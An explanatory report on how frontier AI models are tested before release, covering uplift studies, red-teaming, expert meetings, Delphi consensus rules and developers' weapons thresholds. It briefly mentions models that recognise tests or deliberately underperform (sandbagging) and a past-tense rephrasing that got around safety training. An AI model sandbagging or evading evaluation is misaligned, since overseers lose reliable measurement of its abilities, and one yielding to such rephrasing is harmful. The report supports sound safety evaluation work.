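# Judging what frontier AI models can do before release: expert meetings, testing and red-teaming

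## What is being judged, who judges it, and why the evidence is hard to get

Before a company releases a new frontier AI model, its own staff, and often government and outside researchers, try to establish whether the model could contribute to severe harm. This is called pre-deployment testing. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest any developer has reached. The harms include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and destructive actions that a model takes without being asked. Testing before release matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), because nobody can recall them afterwards.

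Much of this work is about whether an unreleased model could help a novice carry out a serious attack, such as one with a biological weapon. An ability that could contribute to harm on that scale is called a dangerous capability. The UK government's definition, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

Testers look for such an ability with capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and a persistent user may get around the refusal. Testers also use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems run an open-ended search for harmful abilities or failures and change tactics based on the model's responses. Both methods depend on elicitation, which is the effort to bring out the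 model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training.

Uplift measures a model's help by how much better people do at a task with it than with the resources they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds in seconds therefore gives almost no uplift. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government requires further safeguards or restrictions.

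In 2025 three leading developers could not answer the question about the novice with a clear yes or no. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold, though they had not shown that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, citing a lack of "definitive evidence". At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became the first model to set off the company's early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. These companies are rich and have full access to their own models, so a lack of money or access does not explain the difficulty.

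### From a test score to a risk

To judge whether a model should be released, an evaluator has to infer an ability from a test score, a real-world effect from the ability, and a level of risk from the effect.

The score describes only the questions on the test. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across a wider population of similar questions). The two can differ by chance alone. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the 100 are a random sample of the laboratory problems a novice might meet, its accuracy over all such problems could plausibly lie anywhere between about 72% and 88%. Real test questions are rarely a random sample, so the true uncertainty is wider.

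Some errors inflate a model's score. The model may have met the questions during training, or it may pick the right multiple-choice option by a shortcut. Testers can also inflate the score by tuning their prompts on the tasks they later score, so the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) keeps the two sets of tasks separate, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). Other errors lower the score. Outsiders have reportedly built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps, and drawn more hacking ability out of some models than pre-deployment tests had found. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI brought together nearly 200 people from laboratories, universities, governments and safety groups. Its account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, mentions evaluations that run on a fraction of the computing power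 models use in deployment, and benchmarks where models have already surpassed the expert graders. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness), or deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

For the question about the novice, a pass is more informative than a fail. A pass on a fresh problem under fair conditions shows that the model can solve it, while a fail shows only that these testers did not get the answer out of it with their prompts, tools and budget.

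In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Even if that ability is real, a novice using o3 would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials, carry out difficult procedures by hand, and notice when something had gone wrong. People can also misjudge how much a model is helping them. In another of their examples, experienced programmers using the AI tools of the time believed they were working faster but were 19% slower on complex tasks.

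Uplift studies test the effect directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Because it would be irresponsible to have volunteers work on a pathogen, researchers substitute harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and must then argue that success at these predicts success with a pathogen. Early studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants, who may not have resembled the people who might misuse a model. A later study by Anthropic found substantial help on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. There are still no agreed methods, and NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

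Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and testing a model provides little information about either. Someone has to estimate how many people would attempt such an attack, what else would stop them, and whether a model already available would have helped them just as much. UK AISI notes that these estimates often require highly sensitive information about routes to harm and the people who might follow them. AI's contribution is hard to measure even after attacks have happened. Attackers have adopted AI while cyberattacks have become faster and larger in scale, but Bengio and colleagues could not establish how much AI had added to their frequency, since better detection would also raise the number of attacks recorded.

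A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe needs only one of these inferences to fail reliably. This argument was easy to make for weaker models, because they did badly on the test and no further inference followed. Leading models now approach or exceed expert performance on a range of benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical weapons, so the case for safety has to rest more on material barriers, safeguards or the scarcity of capable attackers. Evidence about these is thinner and harder to collect.

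### Who holds which piece of the evidence

The developer knows most about the model, including its training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and its results on internal tests. Much of this stays private, in part for legitimate commercial reasons. The developer also bears most of the immediate burden of caution, because extra weeks of testing can lose it customers to a less careful competitor. The harm from an attack, however, would fall largely on strangers. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure.

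Government institutes can draw on intelligence about who might attack and how, which companies mostly lack. Testing also gives them early warning and time to prepare. But they have interests besides protection. The American body, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with the companies. On its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, NIST also charges the centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". With both duties, the centre has good reason to test well but also some reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies it tests.

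Independent evaluators, the companies and non-profits that test other people's models, can check a developer's claims without having a release of their own at stake. UK AISI attributes much of their value to this independence. Access is a weak point, because a red team that finds nothing after a brief test with limited access has not shown that the risk is low. Evaluators who work at a developer's invitation also have an interest in being invited back.

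Academics bring subject knowledge. A virologist, for example, can tell a protocol that would work from one that only reads well. But academic careers depend on publishing, and results about weapons may be dangerous to share. Some of the research could also breach national-security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Academics cannot repeat a developer's work from scratch either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Civil-society groups are often closer to the people who would bear the harm. They usually see the least evidence, and they have the strongest grounds for complaint when a company decides alone how much risk everyone else should accept. In 2023, the UK government suggested that developers consult outsiders when setting their risk thresholds.

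### How governments came to test models

Government testing of frontier models is about three years old. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI and mandated a shared scientific report. The UK and the US each founded an AI Safety Institute that year, the US one within NIST. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The two institutes later tested a model jointly before its release. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the first model they tested this way was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

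Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned its counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI became CAISSI after President Trump ordered in September 2026 that AI be renamed "super intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*), a change that had less to do with testing. The federal government adopted the term, although some experts find it "more aspirational than accurate" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

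Testing continued after the institutes were renamed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions that have followed the British and American example. Governments have also gained some say over when models are released. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow for capability assessments. The list of concerns has changed, however. In 2024 UK AISI also examined whether models could manipulate people's beliefs or give them harmful advice. CAISI's remit centres on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and extends to the capabilities and vulnerabilities of rival countries' models.

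### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

The second full edition of the report that governments asked for at Bletchley came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chaired a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, an expert panel, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), the panel's members were nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The writers kept full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations.

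They are independent, but they rely on some evidence that isn't. They put an asterisk on every source that comes from an AI company or has mostly company-affiliated authors, including the uplift study that found substantial help.

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Some of the gap comes from benchmarks that do not measure the ability they are supposed to, but some would remain even with good benchmarks. When researchers trained language models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also cannot foresee everything users will try. In one set of experiments, putting a harmful request into the past tense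 was enough to get around a model's safety training.

Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do, so an evaluator cannot correct them by raising or lowering every score by a fixed amount. In the report's discussion of everyday usefulness, the usual complaint is that scores are too high, but in its discussion of danger, the greater worry is that the tests missed an ability.

Policymakers face the same difficulty, called the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change within months, but evidence about their effects takes longer to gather. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The precautions of 2025 were a way of acting early. They can hinder medical research, because much of the biology that would help an attacker also helps researchers, and filters cannot always separate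 the two uses.

The report faces the dilemma too. Its leaders began issuing shorter updates in October 2025 because one report a year could no longer keep up, they wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and its headline example of AI finding software flaws is an agent that identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition. Within months of that edition's publication, Anthropic had found that its unreleased Mythos model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major browsers and operating systems.

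The same trade-off between speed and certainty applies to each release. In 2024, UK AISI estimated that its automated tests took a few days and gave low confidence, while its deepest assessments, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study, could take several weeks. A developer who wants the stronger evidence has to start testing earlier or delay the release.

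## Bringing experts from different sectors together

Developers, government institutes, outside evaluators and academics each hold part of the evidence about a new model, and they meet regularly to compare what they know. Participants mostly try to agree on how to test models, which research is most urgent, and how much access outsiders need. Few of these meetings decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

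Such agreement matters because disputes about a model are often about method. If a developer reports that its model failed a biology test and an outside group reports that it passed, the two may have used different prompts, budgets or scoring rules. Agreeing on a method in advance makes the cause easier to find. Bommasani (2025) argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI policy had ways of producing evidence and some new ways of synthesising it, but "a complete void on consensus formation". Several groups have since tried to fill it.

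### Planning the meeting

An organiser first has to decide what the participants should produce. In December 2025, the Center for Global Development (CGD) in Washington brought 30 experts together for two days to discuss how to evaluate applications of generative AI. CGD wanted a common vocabulary, a playbook for carrying out evaluations, and a basic standard for the organisations that do them, so it could check afterwards whether the meeting had produced these. If a meeting's only stated purpose is to "discuss frontier risk", the organiser can't make that check, and participants may leave believing they agreed when they were using the same words for different things.

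Whom to invite depends on the meeting's purpose. To design a test of whether a model could help a novice with a pathogen, an organiser needs a virologist, someone who has run such tests, and someone who knows how attackers work. To write a rule for developers, the organiser also needs developers, who know what following it would cost, and people who can represent those who would be harmed. Forty people can hold a discussion, but several hundred are too many, so organisers of larger groups rely on questionnaires.

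Participants need the same evidence before they start, or each will argue from memory. Assembling it can be a research project. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) narrowed 748 candidate papers on AI evaluation to 52 and extracted 730 separate recommendations, which two reviewers coded independently. One of the co-authors belongs to Evals-Consensus, which ran a Delphi study (an expert survey in rounds) on evaluation practice, and the review very probably helped supply that study's list of practices. Confidential evidence is harder to circulate. A developer may be willing to summarise its internal tests but not to show them, and outsiders who endorse a conclusion on that basis are vouching for something they cannot check.

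The organiser must also tell participants what they may repeat. Many organisers use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use the information they receive but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. A developer's employee can then admit that a test went badly without the admission being attributed to the company.

The rule protects speakers' identities but not what they say, so another participant could publish the admission itself the next day. Details of how to get a model's help with a weapon therefore need stricter protection, such as a confidentiality agreement or security clearances. In a small field, the rule does not always protect identities either, since an unusual remark about one company's model may reveal the speaker.

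Disagreement easily drops out of the record of a meeting, because whoever writes it up wants a clear result and a participant with an objection may not want to hold everyone else up. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, used its third round to go back to its experts with the points of contention, such as whether developers must systematically test a tool against adversarial attacks. It resolved several by rewording the recommendations and documented the rest for future discussion. Rewording can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also produce a sentence vague enough for both sides to accept. Readers can tell which has happened only if the organisers publish the objections or the earlier wording. It also helps to know which sector an objection came from and what evidence would have answered it.

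Finally, participants should know beforehand whether they can edit the written report, and whether being named in it means that they attended or that they agree with it. Readers often assume that everyone listed as a contributor supports the conclusions.

### Choosing a format

A small closed workshop is quick to arrange and suits sensitive problems because participants can question each other and speak frankly, but the public usually gets only the organiser's summary. At technical meetings of government institutes, many participants run tests themselves and can start using an agreed method afterwards, although each also answers to a government. Research-priority conferences can draw on more countries and institutions, but their discussions of what scientists should work on do not commit any company to changing a product.

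A Delphi study replaces the discussion with anonymous questionnaires. RAND, the American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to explore whether experts agree. Participants rate a list of statements, see how the whole group answered, and may then revise their ratings. The organisers repeat this until the answers converge or the disagreement stabilises. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats anonymity as the purpose of the design, because it prevents the most senior participant from setting the answer in the first round. Under the Chatham House Rule, by contrast, everyone in the room knows who is speaking. A Delphi study also produces numerical results that outsiders can examine. Its weaknesses are that participants mostly respond to statements someone else has written, and that some drop out between rounds.

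### What four meetings produced

The second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety took place in Singapore in May 2026. The first, in April 2025, produced a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the new edition of the list, published in July. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, officials from several government institutes, academics and members of civil-society groups. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on the steering committee, as did senior scientists from China and Singapore.

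The contributors updated the earlier list to reflect a year in which AI agents spread and misuse grew. The 2025 edition had covered assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The contributors added society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because prevention alone had not been enough. Their priorities for testing before release include evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test, uplift studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and secure access for independent testers. A companion report draws on practice at leading developers to set out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

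This is good evidence that specialists from competing companies and countries regard these problems as unsolved, and a reason for caution when a developer claims that its own tests have dealt with one of them.

The government institutes have worked on a narrower question, how to run and report tests. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they met researchers and company representatives in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

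UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus from these discussions and the members' other work. Evaluators should specify what they are testing for before developing or running the test. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, since these call for different elicitation. Members also recommended checking for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and describing each evaluation separately. The main findings should make sense to non-specialists. Tests should reflect real-world conditions and cover different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

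The San Diego discussions left five questions open:

- Should an evaluation use a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real-world harm?
- What should evaluators measure first when money, time and people are short?
- How much should they publish about methods that might help others reproduce a dangerous ability?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model alone?

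Members could therefore agree on how to run and report a test well without agreeing on whether the test must relate to a specific harm. That is a large gap for a release decision, since a well-run test may still measure something irrelevant.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul, this time with civil-society organisations as well as industry. The meeting coincided with the completion of its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, which is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The guidance is more specific than the San Diego list. For example, evaluators should grade every model by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts when they want to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.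 They should also record each refinement to a test and its effect on the results, and compare the automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

The members left out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents, assessments that require a specialist's judgement, and the interpretation of results. They sensibly started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run these first. But someone deciding whether a model could help with a weapon needs much of what the members postponed.

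Individual Network members have since offered answers to three of the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute described how to test a whole system under realistic conditions. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform, ask which results would change it, and run light tests before deeper ones. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), the Canadian institute argued for giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. UK AISI summarises its position as being open about purpose and method while withholding dangerous test questions and ways around a model's safeguards. Each answer is one institute's view, so the questions remain open for the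 Network. UK AISI's summary lists no member's answer on risk models or report templates.

The American institute was cautious about how much had been settled in San Diego. NIST (2026), its parent body, called the result a "preliminary consensus" that reflected many of the institute's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. It also said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The July guidance builds on that American draft. This may be because the Americans had already done the work, but a government that supplies the first draft has more influence over the common method than one that comments on it.

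On 12 May 2026, RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, held a closed workshop on the practical problem of giving outside evaluators, regulators and researchers the access they need. Around 40 experts attended from cybersecurity, frontier AI companies, evaluation organisations and policy institutions. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* describes the matrix they drew up, which set levels of access against risks such as stolen credentials, leaked commercial information and malicious misuse. They rated these risks low, medium or high and listed precautions, including monitoring and controlled test environments.

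The group concluded that outsiders now need deeper access than before, in proportion to the purpose of the evaluation and the risks. It prioritised a shared framework and did not propose a definitive regulatory model. The matrix is useful even to someone who disagrees with its ratings, because they have to specify which risk they mean. The conclusion about deeper access is harder to weigh because RUSI's account does not attribute views to sectors. Readers cannot tell whether the participating company staff, whose employers would have to grant the access, agreed with it.

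### The Delphi study and its consensus rule

A Delphi study should make this kind of disagreement easier to see. Evals-Consensus set out in early 2026 to build agreement on evaluation practice. The newsletter issue *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* described the plan as a preregistered Delphi, meaning the organisers fixed the procedure in advance. This makes it harder to change the definition of consensus once the answers are in. The organisers wanted participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and people could nominate themselves.

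By June they had published guidance on constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, as the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reported. Individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying statement of support. According to an online thread about what is very probably the same study, 121 people in four groups took part and reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices. The groups reportedly disagreed about piloting (trying out a test on a small scale) and readiness checks (making sure everything is in place before the full test begins).

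Whether such a split shows up in the overall result depends on the consensus rule, which varies between Delphi studies. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for studies of scientific publishing, accepted an item if at least 80% of responses rated it 7, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale, and describes 75% as a common threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used a stricter rule for its five-point ratings. At least 90% of responses had to be within one point of the median (the middle response), and more than 60% had to match it exactly.

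As an invented example of how these rules work, suppose the 121 participants formed three groups of 30 and one of 31. One group of 30 objects to piloting, and the other 91 people all give it the same high rating. Evals-Consensus may have used a different rule.

| Rule | Needed among 121 people | Result when one group of 30 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 75% rate the practice highly | 91 | Consensus, with 75.2% in favour |
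| 80% rate the practice highly | 97 | No consensus if all 30 object; consensus if 24 object and 6 agree |
| 90% within one point of the median and over 60% on it | 109 within one point, 73 on the median | No consensus if the 30 rate it two or more points lower; consensus if they rate it one point lower |

Piloting would enter the guidance with a quarter of the panel opposed under the 75% rule, and with four-fifths of one group opposed under the 80% rule. In both cases the organisers could truthfully report a consensus, just as they would for a practice that everyone supported. The percentage in favour also doesn't show how strongly people object, because a lukewarm 5 and a hostile 1 are both below the 7 needed to count as support.

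The result for a failed practice can be just as misleading. If 25 of the 30 objected, support would drop to 96 people, or 79.3%. The practice would then miss the 80% threshold by one vote, even though three groups backed it unanimously. So the five practices that reportedly fell short might include some that a single group blocked and others that people in every group doubted.

Further rounds of rating do not always reveal objections. In the GLOBAL study, an item that met the threshold in the first round was final, so a minority that objected to it had no second round in which to persuade the others.

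When people object to piloting and readiness checks, their reasons may matter more than their number. An evaluator who gets a model five days before release may not want to spend one of those days on a pilot, even if piloting is a good idea in principle. Evaluators also tend to publish little about their preparation. Reuel and colleagues left pilot runs off their public evaluation cards because requiring undocumented details could discourage people from using the cards. Earlier access would answer an objection about time, but someone would need to test the claim that pilots do not improve results.

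Organisers can deal with much of the problem by publishing each group's ratings and reasons beside the total. They could also require 75% support within every group, which would mean 23 people in a group of 30. But then any group, including the developers, could veto a practice it found inconvenient.

### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint about closed meetings is that outsiders cannot see the evidence or question the participants. The usual defence is that people speak more frankly in private and that some of the material is dangerous. This secrecy matters less when outsiders can test the result themselves, as they can with the Network's advice on grading. But when participants say a risk is low based on a company's unpublished data, outsiders have to trust them. Organisers who cannot publish the data can still publish who paid for the meeting, which sectors disagreed and,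 with the participants' consent, who took part.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because many of the people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer or depend on it for access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets terms for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. A frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluators' organisation or do other significant business with it, and the evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings. The signatories also want companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other and with company staff.

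Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers the Forum's approach to independence far too weak. An earlier article had described the Forum's members as tied to the AI industry through donors and staff moves. People involved in the project responded by pointing to its detailed independence guidelines, but Bak-Coleman then found gaps in those. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the guidelines cannot stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh finding will lose them the next invitation.

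These gaps exist at expert meetings too, where participant lists typically give current affiliations but not past ones. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave few people who have worked closely with the newest models. It makes more sense to ask participants about past and prospective ties, let company staff supply facts and explain what a practice would cost their companies, and count their votes separately.

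The choice of participants can also decide the result. Organisers tend to invite people they know, while open calls attract people who already care about the subject. Evals-Consensus let people put themselves forward, which makes the process more open but does not make the participants representative of everyone who builds or tests AI. The proportion in favour of a practice therefore applies only to the panel. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts on 50 proposed practices for AI developers, found higher support among people closer to the developers' technology, so a different mix of participants could have produced different averages. The countries participants come from matter too. The Singapore contributors included Chinese companies and universities, but China does not belong to the Network. Participants at the RUSI meeting called for more involvement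 from outside Western institutions.

Another complaint is that experts agree only on what nobody would dispute. The 2023 survey found "a remarkably high level of agreement", and no respondent disagreed that developers should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. More than two years later, the San Diego participants could not agree on whether an evaluation should use a risk model. A Delphi study that takes its list from published recommendations also starts with practices that somebody already favours, so a high rate of consensus is not surprising.

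The organisers in Singapore focused on research priorities because, they argued, companies and countries can share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage, even while they compete on capabilities. UK AISI described the eight areas agreed in San Diego as "not exhaustive" and published the unresolved questions beside them. Even the uncontroversial points are not yet common practice. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. A modest agreement gives outsiders something to hold evaluators to, but it does not show that the people who agreed will change what they do.

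Treating expert opinion as a measurement is the mistake with the worst consequences for a release decision. A Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger", according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, and the most common error in papers that use the method is presenting consensus as proof that something works. If most of the 121 participants endorsed piloting, that would be a reason to try it, but researchers would have to compare tests with and without a pilot to find out whether it makes results more accurate.

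Forty specialists may agree that a new model could not guide a novice through a virology procedure, but if they have seen only its predecessors or the same company summary, they may all be wrong for the same reason. Adding ten more who had read the same summary would not help much. If the specialists have examined the new model's answers, they have evidence, but it comes from those answers and the conditions in which testers obtained them, not from the specialists' agreement.

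The specialists can decide which procedure to test, what resources the comparison group should have, and what result would count as a warning. They can identify where they disagree and what evidence would settle the disagreement. They can also estimate how likely a harm is, though those estimates need checking too. If they agree on the test before anyone sees the results, the developer will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result.

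## Using expert judgement to link capabilities to harm

Nobody can directly test whether a new model would cause an epidemic, so testers measure narrower abilities, such as whether the model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. Experts then judge how much that ability would matter to someone trying to do harm. To do this they need a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help.

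The government institutes that met in San Diego left open whether every evaluation needs a threat model, which describes how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. The leading developers base their thresholds on threat models. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit evaluator, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies.

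### From a feared harm to a test

"AI could help terrorists make biological weapons" is too vague to test. A more useful threat model might describe two or three people with science degrees but no specialist training, who want to produce and release a known pathogen and have an AI model, the internet and a modest budget. Changing any of these details changes the test. For example, an AI model that explains basic techniques adds little to a state laboratory whose staff already know them, but one that could design a new agent might add a great deal. Meta's framework, which METR quotes, has separate scenarios for small groups with low or moderate skills, for well-resourced experts producing agents as dangerous as known ones, and for experts developing new agents.

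The next job is to divide the attack into steps and ask specialists how often such a group would complete each one today. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance that a group completes that step if it has completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance without a model | Most that perfect help could multiply overall success | Possible stand-in for a test | What the stand-in leaves out |
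|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 2 times | Written plans that experts grade | Whether the group could carry out the plan |
| Obtaining materials | 20% | 5 times | A simulated purchasing task with harmless goods | How real suppliers would react |
| Laboratory work | 10% | 10 times | Troubleshooting questions, or a harmless procedure that novices carry out | Manual skill in the first case, the differences from a real pathogen in the second |
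| Release | 50% | 2 times | Expert review of the model's answers under tight security | Conditions outside the laboratory |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.5%, or one success in 200 attempts. A model that planned perfectly could only double that, because half of all groups get through planning without it. Only one group in ten gets through the laboratory work, so perfect help there could multiply overall success by ten. Testers who are short of time should start with the steps where most groups fail, and they depend heavily on experts to identify those steps. If the experts are wrong, even a well-run test will measure help with steps that most groups can complete on their own.

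Suppose a model raises success in the laboratory from 10% to 30%, and overall success therefore rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. With two attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.03 a year. If the model also encourages twice as many people to try, it rises to 0.06. A laboratory trial would measure only the tripling, so someone has to estimate the other figures.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to set a threshold. If policymakers will accept at most a doubling of overall success, and the model helps only in the laboratory, success there can rise from 10% to 20%. A trial would then reach the warning line if the model doubled the novices' success rate, provided experts accept the harmless procedure as a fair substitute for the harmful one.

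Many tests are further removed from laboratory work than that. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested how helpful the model was to novices, how well it automated some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. An expert has to judge how much a given score on a question set would raise a group's chances in the laboratory before anyone can use that score in the calculation. Testers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold at the score human specialists get, which is easy to measure, but a novice using a model that scores as well as a virologist would still be inexperienced in laboratory work.

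### How three companies word their thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, but the wording below comes from version 3.0. None of the three frameworks' thresholds for biological weapons includes a test score or a probability of harm.

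| Company | Known weapons | New weapons | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | It can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one | For new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
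| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create a known threat | Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle without people | For the High level, the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Same wording | A world without generative AI |

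Crossing a threshold has different consequences at each company. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High level, and during development for those that reach its Critical level. Google DeepMind has added lower "tracked" levels that trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical one, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic commits to maintaining its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous answers. It also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

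The words "significantly" and "meaningful" leave the most room for judgement. In the invented example, the model raises overall success from 0.5% to 1.5%. One expert might stress that the risk has tripled, and another that the model adds only one success per hundred attempts. Google DeepMind's wording, "expected harm", is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know, but no capability test measures it.

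The companies also define "novice" differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example of a basic background. Microsoft calls someone with that sort of education "medium-skilled", while the Emirati company G42 uses "novice" for someone with only introductory biology. Trials of the same model could therefore lead to different conclusions depending on whether they recruit biology graduates or people who have never worked in a laboratory.

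The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose each new generation of models adds three percentage points to a novice's chance of success, starting from 2%, and a company reacts only to a gain of at least five points. If it compares each model with the previous one, it will never react, even though the chance reaches 17% after five generations. If it compares each model with the original 2%, it will react at the second generation. This is a good reason to use fixed baselines such as 2021 or 2023, even though they look dated.

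Companies use "cannot rule out" as a standard of proof when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI used the phrase when test results and expert assessments suggested that a new model might have critical cyber capabilities. The phrase could describe a 5% chance that a model has crossed the threshold or a 60% chance. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two companies with the same threshold and evidence could both see a 20% chance that a model has crossed the threshold and still act differently, if one takes precautions whenever it can't rule out a danger and the other waits until the danger is probable.

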